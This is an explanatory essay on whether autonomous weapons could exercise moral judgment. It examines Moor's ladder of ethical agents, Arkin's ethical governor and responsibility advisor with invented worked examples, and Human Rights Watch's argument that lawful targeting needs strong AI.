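# Moral judgment in autonomous weapons: whether machines could exercise it, and why people would still have to answer for the killing

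## What moral judgment in a weapon would mean

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Governments have argued about such weapons for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They still disagree about how to regulate the weapons and whether new rules should be binding. The treaty's latest review conference, in November 2026, agreed only to continue the work for two more years, as Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

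Some engineers and lawyers have proposed that the weapon itself should judge, before it fires, whether the attack is morally and legally permissible. This raises the questions of whether a machine can make such judgments and, if it made them well, whether a person should still have to answer for the people it killed.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The phrase "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, as Just Security complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The definition above is close to the US Department of Defense's, which DefenseScoop quoted in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The campaign group Human Rights Watch defines these weapons slightly differently in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), as ones that select targets by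 processing sensor data rather than through human input. Under either definition, the person who switches the weapon on may not know what it will hit, when or where. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, so a crude gun wired to a motion sensor counts as autonomous, while a drone with sophisticated software does not if its pilot chooses every target.

People can play three roles while such machines operate, and the usual shorthand for them, which Human Rights Watch also used in its earlier report *Losing Humanity*, speaks of a loop:

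- In the loop, a person approves each attack. The machine may find the target, but it fires only on command.
- On the loop, the machine selects and fires while a person watches and can veto.
- Out of the loop, nobody takes any part after activation.

A weapon under a supervisor with a veto still counts as autonomous, because it doesn't wait for approval. But the line between having a supervisor and having none is blurry. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), gives the example of a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving inside a set area. Its commander can switch it off, but it's unclear whether that makes him a supervisor. The entry treats the difference as one of degree, which seems right. According to the military analyst Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, the operator of a US gun that shoots down incoming rockets has about half a second to override it, and few operators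 care to.

American policy doesn't require any one of these arrangements. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the rules then in force did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the 2023 revision requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

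### A gun that fires without judging

The Phalanx is a gun that defends warships at close range against missiles and aircraft. The US Navy first installed one in 1980. It fires 20mm rounds at 3,000 to 4,500 a minute, and according to the Navy, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself. The evaluation covers only whether an approaching object is a threat, and the gun has no way to judge whether destroying the object would be right.

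For that reason, some writers refuse to call the Phalanx autonomous. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021), the political theorist Ross Bellaby describes a simple link from stimulus to response, with no evaluation of whether to shoot, and calls the process "automatic and not autonomous". The Pentagon's definition still counts the Phalanx as autonomous when it fires without anyone approving the shot. That definition is more useful because it distinguishes a weapon that fires on its own from one that judges on its own.

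Moral judgment means deciding whether an act is permissible in the circumstances by weighing the reasons for and against it. People made this judgment in advance for the Phalanx when they decided that the gun may shoot down anything that approaches the ship the way a missile does. Such a fixed rule is usually safe on the open sea.

### Two rules that ask for more than measurement

Deciding in advance is much harder on land, among civilians. Two rules of the law of war matter most here. Distinction requires that attacks be directed only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

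Good sensors could locate a rocket launcher in a courtyard, measure the speed of a man running towards it from the house next door, count the people in that house and estimate the odds that a blast would bring down its wall. But these data would not show whether the man belongs to the launcher's crew or is fetching a child who was playing there, because that depends on what he is trying to do. If a strike would probably kill the five people in the house, whether those deaths are excessive depends on what the launcher is about to be used for and how much its loss would matter. There is no common unit for comparing the deaths with the value of destroying the launcher, so a person or a machine has to weigh one against the other.

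Human Rights Watch illustrates distinction with the example of a soldier who tells a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by understanding their intentions. It also claims that no robot could do this, which is a prediction about machines and needs its own evidence. An older, more mundane worry is that a machine can fail at distinction because its sensors are inadequate, long before its judgment is tested. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Bellaby quotes, thought that cameras, infrared and radar might be able to establish that something is human, but not much else.

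### Moor's ladder of ethical machines

A wristwatch and a judge can both affect people for good or ill. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor gave terms for the cases between them, which later writers adopted.

His lowest category is *ethical impact agents*, machines whose actions have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time qualifies, and so does every weapon.

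Moor's next category is *implicit ethical agents*, whose designers built ethical considerations in as fixed limits. His examples are cash machines, which must pay out the right amount and often cap daily withdrawals, and cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. A missile that disarmed itself over any hospital on a stored map would also be an implicit ethical agent, and it would do the right thing there without reasoning.

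*Explicit ethical agents* can identify ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. Such a machine would act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". *Full ethical agents*, the highest category, also have the consciousness, intentionality and free will that we usually attribute to one another. Normal adults are the standard example.

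Letting weapons judge their own attacks means building explicit ethical agents. A machine that could deal with the courtyard would have to be one. But such a machine may differ little from one with built-in limits. Moor conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. If the missile checks the hospital map, then a count of the people nearby, then a written rule about how many deaths are too many, it isn't obvious when checking becomes reasoning.

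The term "moral agent" belongs at the top of the ladder. A moral agent can act on moral reasons and deserve blame or praise for what it does. Some authors use "artificial moral agent" more loosely, as Vincent Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, because software engineers call many kinds of programs agents. In that sense, the term implies nothing about responsibility. Stevens Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, restricts the term further, arguing that Moor's weaker agents aren't agents at all. We can accept his use of the word and still keep the ladder, because it sorts machines by what they do.

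Moor argues that explicit ethical reasoning is possible without consciousness, just as a chess program can play well without any awareness of the game because it gets the relevant information and processes it properly. The analogy is a little weak because people agree on what counts as winning at chess but not always on what counts as acting ethically. Moor would reply that people manage to act ethically without an algorithm, so a machine might use whatever equivalent procedure they use, and that we can test it as we test people, by asking for its justifications and judging whether they are sound. In 2009, before large language models, he considered the lack of common sense the most serious objection, since computers did badly in open, unpredictable surroundings. How much of that objection still applies to large language models is an empirical question.

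### Writing the rules in, or learning them

In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach sorted the strategies for building moral judgment into machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. They aimed only for machines that act as if they were moral agents, and left open whether any machine could really be one.

A top-down designer picks an ethical theory or a body of rules, encodes it in software, and has the program rank the available actions by how acceptable they are. She must also choose between hard constraints, which the program may never violate, and soft ones, which it may stretch for other goals, as *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) explains. For a weapon, "never fire on a person who is surrendering" would be a natural hard constraint and "avoid damage to houses" a soft one. This approach runs into difficulty when principles conflict or recommend nothing.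 Some principles also require more computation than any machine can do, because the consequences of an act have no natural end. The designer can realistically hope only for a "bounded morality" that works as long as each situation fits the constraints she foresaw. She also has to decide which principles to encode, and Bellaby observes that Kant's absolute prohibitions, a utilitarian weighing of consequences and the just war tradition yield very different instructions, especially about killing.

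A bottom-up designer starts from cases. She might collect thousands of past attacks that military lawyers have marked as permissible or not, and train a program until its classifications match theirs. The program learns whatever pattern separates the permissible attacks from the rest, without anyone writing down a principle. According to Wallach (2007), the approach is inspired by evolution, child development, theories of learning, and the engineering practice of tuning a system until it works. Allen and colleagues thought a developmental approach might prove the most practicable, but they also noted how unreliably it works on human beings.

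Hybrids mix the two, for instance by putting hard limits around a program that has learned the rest.

If a weapon follows explicit rules, an investigator can in principle find the rule behind its decision. She may not be able to trace a trained network's decision in the same way because, as Müller explains, even the programmers don't really know which patterns in the data the system has used.

### Answering for a death

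Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a minibus full of civilians. Three things might go well or badly afterwards, and people often confuse them with one another.

One is traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records how a system reached an output. Investigators might learn from the logs that the software classified the minibus as a missile truck because of a long metal object on the roof. Another is responsibility, which means being connected to a harm in a way that makes blame, or a duty to explain or repair, fitting. The commander who sent the weapon into a busy street without checking for traffic may be responsible whether or not there are logs. The last is accountability, which means being required to answer for a harm before others who can impose consequences, such as a court martial or a parliamentary inquiry.

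Good records, responsibility and being held to account don't always go together in practice. Perfect logs might never be read, and although good records help a court, they can't take the place of a defendant. A commander can be fully responsible and never face a hearing, while a junior operator can face one for something that was hardly her doing.

Moor says that we could hold a robot without full agency responsible only in the sense that it caused the harm, and then repair or reprogram it. Allen and colleagues compare a machine that unknowingly does harm to a toaster that catches fire. We don't blame the toaster, though its designers may be at fault. According to *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), from the Romanian outlet Prompt Media, the United Nations takes the same position in law: states and the people involved in decisions to use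 these weapons remain responsible, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". In philosophy, autonomy is what makes someone a responsible person, while in robotics it means how far a system runs without human control. Müller points out that a machine can have a lot of technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility.

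### Why good judgment would not be enough

Whether a machine can judge an attack is a question of competence. People disagree about whether judging an attack would require strong AI, which in this debate means a machine, conscious or not, with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. Evidence can settle much of this, at least for particular kinds of attack.

A high score for moral judgment doesn't establish who answers for the deaths, because that depends on how people are related to what the machine did. Even a machine that judged attacks very well would sometimes be wrong, and then a family would want to know who did this to them. Someone would have to answer for its correct verdicts too, since proportionality allows some attacks that are expected to kill civilians. That person should be able to say why those deaths were acceptable, and should face consequences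 if the reasons were bad. An explicit ethical agent might print out its reasons, but it would have nothing to lose if they were bad.

Being good at making a decision doesn't settle whether one should be the one to make it. In a milder example from Moor, a robot might be perfectly competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, but she could still reasonably prefer to decide for herself.

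Skill at judging may even make the trouble worse. The more of the judging a weapon does, the less its operator and commander decide about any particular death, and the less clear it is what to blame them for. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that the result could be a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Others reply that somebody still chose to use the weapon, and that this person, as *Warfare* suggests, may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. The difficulty is far milder with the Phalanx, which judges nothing, because people decided beforehand what it may shoot at and can answer for that decision.

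## Arkin's ethical governor

The Phalanx's designers chose a crude rule in advance for what it may shoot at. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to see how far the same approach could go with many more rules, taken from the laws of war and a mission's orders, and software that applies them before every shot. Between 2007 and 2009, his group produced the most fully specified design for a weapon that checks its own attacks.

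The US Army funded the work with a grant that Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, put at $300,000 over three years. The magazine quoted Arkin as calling it "a hard sell" and said it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the result. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described the goal as an artificial "conscience" that would limit what a robot could do, with accountability built in from the start.

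### A check between proposing and firing

The governor is software that sits between the program controlling the robot and the robot's weapons. Arkin named it after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Only the controlling program proposes attacks, and the governor lets each one through, alters it or stops it. When it stops one, it reports to the robot's planning software and the operator which rule prevented the attack.

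Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, put the requirement formally. Call the robot's proposed response ρ, and let P_unethical be the set of all lethal responses that would be unethical. The robot may carry out ρ only if

ρ ∉ P_unethical

If ρ is not in the set of permitted responses, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, or with an acceptable alternative. This rule alone requires only that the robot not kill wrongly, which nobody disputes. The important part is how the software determines which responses belong in the set.

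It does this with constraints, which are rules stored as records with seven fields. The rule protecting cultural property shows what goes into them:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition (the alternative is obligation) |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A text forbidding attacks on buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and so on |
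| Classification | A category that fixes the order in which the software applies the rules |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions are for human readers. The last field determines whether the rule blocks an attack. It is a statement that the software evaluates as true or false once it has the facts. "Discriminated" here means that the robot has identified the target with enough confidence.

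The prototype keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in a long-term store, and the design requires two people to authorise any change to them. A short-term store holds the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces on a particular mission may or must use force.

The facts come from the robot's sensors and outside intelligence. The perception software labels each possible target, for example as "combatant", with a certainty λ between 0 and 1. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ that λ has to reach.

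### How the governor decides

The governor considers an attack only if someone has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it, and if there is a military need. It then runs four tests in order:

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty, so λ ≥ τ.
2. Every active prohibition must come out false. If the prohibitions are f₁ to fₘ, then ¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₘ must be true.
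3. At least one active obligation must come out true. If the obligations are o₁ to oₙ, then o₁ ∨ o₂ ∨ … ∨ oₙ must be true.
4. There must be a way to carry out the attack that keeps the expected damage to civilians acceptable.

If any test fails, the robot does not fire. If a target it had already identified has surrendered or is wounded, it sends a request for friendly forces to take that person prisoner.

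The third test is unusual because the laws of war mostly cover what soldiers may do. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission isn't enough to justify a machine killing someone, and that it should attack only when its orders require it to. The advantage is that the robot can't pick victims on its own initiative, since a person must have ordered attacks on that kind of target. But the robot also has to fire whenever all four tests are met, even at a straggler whom a soldier would be allowed to shoot but might choose to spare.

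The fourth test is where proportionality comes in. The software starts with the most effective weapon on board and goes through every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would violate a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital. For the rest it estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings, a total that the code calls "carnage", and keeps the position with the lowest figure. Then it looks up whether that much damage is acceptable, given a rating from 1 to 5 of how important the target is:

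| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the damage is too great, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon is acceptable, the software does not allow the attack. Arkin's group stressed that the values in this table were hypothetical.

Let D(w, r) be the expected damage from weapon w released at position r, and let A(n) be the most damage the table allows for a target of necessity n. The governor picks the most effective weapon w for which the smallest D(w, r) over r is no greater than A(n).

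Arkin wanted the design to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of "double intention", which requires attackers to actively try to reduce civilian deaths rather than merely tolerate the ones they foresee. The search does this when it compares release positions for one weapon. But it stops at the first acceptable weapon without checking whether a smaller one would kill fewer people, so it may not find the least harmful attack.

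### An invented attack, with numbers

The rocket launcher in the courtyard is again the example, with five people in the house next door. All the figures here are invented. Damage means expected civilian deaths, the sum of each person's chance of being killed. It is low up to 1 expected death, medium above 1 and up to 5, and high above 5.

A drone identifies the launcher with λ = 0.94, and the commander has set τ at 0.90. No prohibition applies to the target itself, and an order to attack rocket launchers in the area is active. The attack therefore passes the first three tests. But the commander has rated the launcher's military necessity at 2, so the table allows only low damage.

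The software tries a 500-pound bomb first:

- From the north, each of the five people has a 0.8 chance of dying, so D = 5 × 0.8 = 4.0.
- From the south, the chance is 0.5 each, so D = 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.
- From the east, the blast would damage a clinic, so the software discards that position without counting anyone.

The lowest D for the bomb is 2.5, which is medium and therefore too high. The software then evaluates a smaller missile. From the north, the missile would endanger three people in the front room at 0.3 each, so D = 0.9. From the west, it would endanger two people at 0.15 each, so D = 0.3. Since 0.3 is low, the governor allows the drone to fire the missile from the west.

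Suppose the commander had rated the launcher at 3 instead of 2. Medium damage is then acceptable, so the governor approves the bomb from the south and never evaluates the missile. Expected deaths rise from 0.3 to 2.5, although nothing in the courtyard has changed. If the commander had instead set τ at 0.95, there would have been no attack.

If the perception software labels the man running towards the launcher a combatant, his death no longer counts as civilian damage. The hard part of the case was deciding whether he belonged to the crew or was fetching a child, and the governor receives that decision as an input.

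### Two missions in a simulator

Arkin's group built a prototype and ran it in MissionLab, its own software for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs flew a fixed route in search of enemy forces. Its controlling program proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so the simulation included attacks for the governor to block.

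On one mission, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. Arkin's group based this scenario loosely on a 2006 event in which the US military decided not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack and listed the rule on cultural property as the reason.

The governor reached the right result because of where the fighters were standing. The rule doesn't mention mourning or funerals, so it would not have stopped the attack if the same fighters had been burying someone on an unmarked hillside inside the permitted zone. It covered the cemetery only because somebody had decided to count cemeteries as cultural landmarks.

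In the other mission, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor rejected a position from which a bomb would have damaged the hospital. It then found one that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. No position would have eliminated the risk to civilians, and the table allowed limited damage, so the governor approved the attack.

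These runs show that the software could apply its rules and search for a less harmful attack. They are weak evidence of how it would perform in a real war, because the simulation supplied the difficult facts: that the convoy was the enemy's, where the hospital stood, how far each weapon's blast would reach and how much the target mattered. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that identifying targets accurately enough was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually. Human Rights Watch's doubt that a robot can read intentions therefore concerns the information the governor would be given.

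Later researchers tried to prove mathematically that governors of this kind always follow their rules. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, worked on one that predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and then selects among them by a safety and ethical logic. Such a proof would be valuable in a weapon, but it would not show that the rules themselves are good.

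### Robots compared with soldiers

Arkin claimed that a robot could behave better in war than soldiers do, not that it would behave perfectly. He thought that soldiers' conduct was a low standard to beat.

Arkin's evidence that human soldiers set a low bar includes a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which he quotes at length in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. About 10% of the soldiers and marines surveyed, who had served in Iraq, reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% overall thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Some 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Angry respondents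 were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

Arkin gives several reasons why robots might do better than human soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when it isn't sure who is approaching. It has no anger or fear. It could have better sensors than a soldier's eyes and ears, and it could combine information from many sources before firing. It might also report misconduct by the people around it, who might behave better knowing that. And it need not fit new information to what it already expects, a human habit that Arkin thinks helped cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

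The point about self-protection is the most persuasive, because a robot that doesn't need to protect itself would lack a common reason for shooting too early. But this supports unmanned weapons in general, since a person who controls a robot from a distance isn't in danger either. Arkin replies that distance can numb people to killing, and cites documented abuses with remotely piloted drones. Still, assessing his design would require comparing a governed robot with a well-supervised remote operator, and the survey of troops in Iraq doesn't do that. Armies would also have to be willing to lose expensive robots, and Arkin and colleagues admit that there is no guarantee anyone would build a robot that puts civilians' lives above its own survival.

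Machines make mistakes that have nothing to do with fear or anger. Filler's 2026 book chapter on command and military AI (*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*) gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities, where certain behaviour reliably indicates hostility. In the countryside, the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life, and the algorithm would wrongly classify it as hostile. Filler argues that people who think machines are morally superior mistake consistency for morality, and adds that a machine that doesn't seek revenge can't recognise mercy either.

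Arkin could accept most of this and still say that fewer civilians would die. That is an empirical claim, and he was sometimes cautious about it. He was "convinced" that robots could outperform soldiers ethically, but he also wrote that it was too early to tell whether his own project would succeed. The unsolved problems he listed included turning treaties into rules that a machine can use in real time and telling combatants from noncombatants. Solving those two problems would provide most of what the governor needs to work.

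### Judgments made beforehand

A more basic objection is that the governor only applies moral judgments that people made when they wrote the constraints, rated the target and filled in the table. In the invented attack, for example, the choice between the missile and the bomb depended on the difference between a 2 and a 3, which the commander had chosen before the drone took off.

Another part of Arkin's design makes the same point in a stranger way. He added an "ethical adaptor", which restricts a robot after it has done unexpected harm. The adaptor keeps a number called guilt. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first, and past a maximum it can't use any weapon until people have reviewed what happened. Nobody claimed that the robot would feel guilty. Arkin and colleagues calculate the increase as

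Guilt = a(β − θ)

where β measures how bad the outcome was, θ is a threshold for the particular robot, and a is a scaling factor that is lower on more important missions.

In one simulated attack, a bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, though the robot had predicted no harm to either. The deaths themselves added 2 points to β, exceeding the permitted level of civilian casualties added 50, and exceeding the permitted damage to buildings added 25. The factor a then reduced the total by a quarter. On this scale, damage to a building beyond the permitted level counts far more than a death within the permitted number. The designers said they had chosen the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders, but a person would have to choose the weights for any real version too.

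Arkin can reply that judging beforehand is an advantage. The laws of war are judgments that people made in advance, when they had time to think and were not under fire. People can also inspect and correct a written rule. This is a good defence of the prohibitions, most of which restate existing law. It doesn't work as well for the table, because no treaty sets how many deaths a target of necessity 3 is worth. Filler argues that proportionality can't be fully encoded. An algorithm can estimate the physical damage to a shrine, but not what its loss would mean to the people who worship there.

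In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) called attempts to handle robot morality by algorithm "misleading and dangerous" in their present form. He argues in part that the comparison with Watt's steam-engine governor hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work because a runaway engine is no use to him. An army, however, may want to destroy a target that its governor protects, and the army also sets the governor.

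Arkin's safeguards against this are limited. He required two people to authorise an override or a change to the stored laws of war, but that requirement doesn't cover a commander who rates a launcher at 3.

### Signing for a mission

If people make the judgments, those people can be identified. Arkin's group designed and partly implemented a second program, the responsibility advisor, to do this. They offered it as an answer to Sparrow's worry about a responsibility gap, which they thought could be closed if responsibility was assigned explicitly at every step.

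Before a mission, the operator goes through five stages:

1. She enters her name, military identity number and the date of her last training, and the system checks whether she has authority to proceed.
2. She chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. She reads the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, and ticks a box for each. After each one the program shows her related cases from the news, with the laws that applied.
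4. She does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since her training.
5. She types her name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission.

The program passes the constraints to the governor only after this. In this scheme, the operator accepts part of the responsibility, as do the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into a form the machine can use.

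The operator can also override the governor through the advisor. If the governor allows an attack, she can stop it at once, without explanation. If the governor forbids one, the program shows her each rule she would be breaking, and she has to tick it off. A second authorised person, ideally her immediate superior, must also approve. The system then sends a message about the override to military lawyers and international authorities, in the hope that knowing this will make people hesitate. Arkin's group thought it might be wiser to leave out this kind of override, so that the system could err only by not firing.

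The underlying logic is an exclusive "or". Let G be true if the governor gives permission to fire and O be true if the operator overrides it. The weapon can fire when

G ⊕ O

is true, meaning that exactly one of the two is true. Taken literally, this has an odd consequence. Suppose that the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to save someone. If the governor then also withdraws its permission while her override is still in place, the formula switches back to "fire". The two-person requirement would presumably prevent that in practice, but it shows why stopping an attack and forcing one should have separate controls.

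To test the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and tried to log on and set up two missions, one based on the cemetery and one on video of a helicopter crew killing a wounded man. The test showed only that the program displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions. The group planned further experiments to find out whether people who used the advisor would follow the laws of war more closely than people who didn't.

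### Whether the record secures accountability

The advisor's records would give investigators traceability, but Filler argues that accountability requires a human being to answer for what happened. Filler doesn't dismiss logs, because human decisions under stress are opaque too, and a machine may leave a fuller record of what it considered and rejected than a person could. But somebody would still have to use that record as evidence to hold a commander to account.

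Suppose the hypothetical missile strike goes wrong and kills four people in the house. The records could show that the drone identified its target with 94% certainty and predicted 0.3 deaths, that the commander rated the launcher at 2, and that a particular operator typed her name that morning. These records would help a court, but it would still have to decide whether 2 was a reasonable rating, whether the operator understood the limits of the system she signed for, and whether the error was hers at all. If the blast model was faulty, she may not be the right person to blame, even though her signature is on the record.

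Someone with the power to act on the record also has to read it. Arkin's design automatically notifies lawyers when people override the governor, but not when the governor approves an attack, even though a weapon that worked as intended would do most of its killing in attacks the governor approved. An army could decide to review every attack, but that would be an institutional decision that the software can't make.

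Filler worries that procedures like these could even weaken people's sense of responsibility. Layers of calculation and validation can become what the chapter calls a "moral car wash" that leaves leaders feeling that the system authorised the killing and that they didn't choose it. An operator may come to think that completing a checklist fulfils her responsibility. To prevent this, Filler would require commanders to understand when a system is reliable and when it isn't, and would deny them the authority to use it if they can't explain that.

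Arkin's own survey suggests that holding an operator responsible because she signed would conflict with a common intuition. Its respondents included soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public. They held the soldier most responsible for the lethal mistakes of a robot under his direct control. When the robot was autonomous, they shifted more of the blame to the robot and its maker, and 40% held the robot responsible to a significant or very significant extent. These opinions don't settle who is actually responsible, but they would affect how readily an operator saw herself as responsible for the deaths.

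Arkin's best defense is that he never offered the advisor as a complete solution. His group wrote that it would be naive to expect it to solve every problem of responsibility, and that establishing guilt for human war crimes is often daunting too. The fair comparison is with how armies establish responsibility now. Many troops won't commit to reporting a comrade who has killed an innocent person, so a log that doesn't depend on anyone coming forward is an improvement. The advisor also weakens some familiar excuses, since a commander who has read and accepted each order to kill can't easily claim later that he didn't know what the weapon would attack.

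Arkin's group also argued that a robot's beliefs can be examined in a way that a soldier's can't, so responsibility can be traced to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it. They limited this argument to robots with explicit rules and excluded machines that learn. That exclusion matters more now than it did in 2009, because a modern weapon could apply Arkin's constraints as explicit rules but rely on a trained neural network to identify what its sensors detect, and investigators may be unable to trace the network's decisions.

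## Human Rights Watch and the claim that strong AI is needed

Arkin's governor can check an attack only after something else has identified the enemy. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which considered his design and a more ambitious alternative, a weapon with strong AI. They concluded that neither would make autonomous weapons lawful, and they asked governments to ban the weapons before anyone built them.

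### What people expected from strong AI

The definition of strong AI used in the weapons debate comes from John McGinnis, a law professor. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) considered such machines plausible, assuming that thinking doesn't have to happen in a brain, that computer hardware would match the brain's capacity (probably between 2025 and 2030), and that programmers could write the software.

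McGinnis also hoped that robots would make wars less destructive. Armies often use lethal force to protect their own soldiers, so an army that risked only machines could more often use nonlethal weapons such as stun guns. The legal standard of proportionality might also become stricter, because protecting troops would less often justify force. In the long run, he thought, robots might also tell civilians from fighters better than other weapons do.

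Human Rights Watch somewhat inaccurately presented McGinnis as an advocate of weapons with strong AI. He wrote that computer-driven weapons need not involve strong AI, and most of his reasons for expecting less destruction apply equally to remotely controlled robots, as does Arkin's point about self-protection. His writing is a good source for the definition of strong AI but offers little support for the claim that lawful weapons require it.

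The UK Ministry of Defence came closer to that claim. In 2011, according to Human Rights Watch, it recognised that autonomous weapons would need "some form of artificial intelligence" to comply fully with the laws of war. It defined true artificial intelligence as the capacity to think like a human, or better, and distinguished this from "complex and clever automated systems". The ministry estimated that such intelligence could arrive in 5 to 15 years, between 2016 and 2026.

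Human Rights Watch replied that strong AI did not exist and that many experts doubted it ever would. Noel Sharkey told the organisation that strong AI would stay science fiction for at least a hundred years, and maybe forever. Armies would probably field autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether strong AI was possible. Even a machine with human-like cognition would lack emotion, compassion and the ability to understand people.

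The last reply makes the others less important. If lawful killing requires compassion and strong AI would lack it, it hardly matters when strong AI arrives. Its arrival could matter a great deal, though, if good reasoning is enough for lawful killing.

### The argument as premises

Human Rights Watch never set out its case as a formal argument, but much of it fits this form:

1. Lawful and moral targeting requires reading people's intentions, handling situations that nobody foresaw, and weighing values that no formula can compare.
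2. Only a machine with general human intelligence could do these things.
3. No machine has general human intelligence.

It follows that no machine can target lawfully and morally. Human Rights Watch would add that even general intelligence wouldn't be enough, but the simpler argument is worth testing because each of the three abilities relates to general intelligence differently.

### Reading intentions: the mother and the toy guns

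Human Rights Watch adapted its best-known example from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello. In the example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, and would hold fire. An autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals, and attack.

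Guarini and Bello argue that we often work out what others feel by drawing on our own feelings, which a machine doesn't have. But there are other ways to do it. A vet can tell that a dog is about to bite without sharing its state of mind, because she has seen many dogs and knows what a stiff tail and a fixed stare usually lead to. A machine might learn to recognize a frightened parent in the same way. Its lack of feelings doesn't settle whether it would learn well enough, which is an empirical question.

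A weapon might also get the right result here without understanding anybody. In a reply to Human Rights Watch, Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, proposed that software could combine sensor readings into a likelihood that a person is a lawful target (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2013). Finding that the person is a child would lower that likelihood a lot, and finding a weapon would raise it.

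Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that 9 in 10 people in the area who carry something gun-shaped are fighters, so the odds are 9 to 1. Suppose also that 1% of those fighters are the size of a small child, but that 60% of the others are, since most of them are children with toys. When the weapon detects a child-sized person with a gun-shaped object, the odds become

(9 × 0.01) : (1 × 0.60) = 0.09 : 0.60

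which is a probability of about 13% that the person is a fighter. If people have told the weapon not to fire below 90%, it holds fire.

The law has a similar default. An attacker who is in real doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, although Schmitt notes that slight doubt isn't enough. The doubt must be enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, which varies with the circumstances, and he admits that translating this threshold into software would be very hard. I avoided the same difficulty by inventing my figures. They would be badly wrong in a war where the enemy recruits children, and someone would have to notice that and change them.

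So the toy guns show that a weapon needs good perception and a cautious threshold to hold fire, not that it needs general intelligence, though a cautious weapon would miss some real fighters. Caution helps less in another case Human Rights Watch described, in which a robot sentry has shot an intruder once and he is lying on the ground. He may be badly wounded, slightly wounded, faking, or just knocked over by the blast. Waiting might endanger the people the sentry guards, and shooting again might be a crime.

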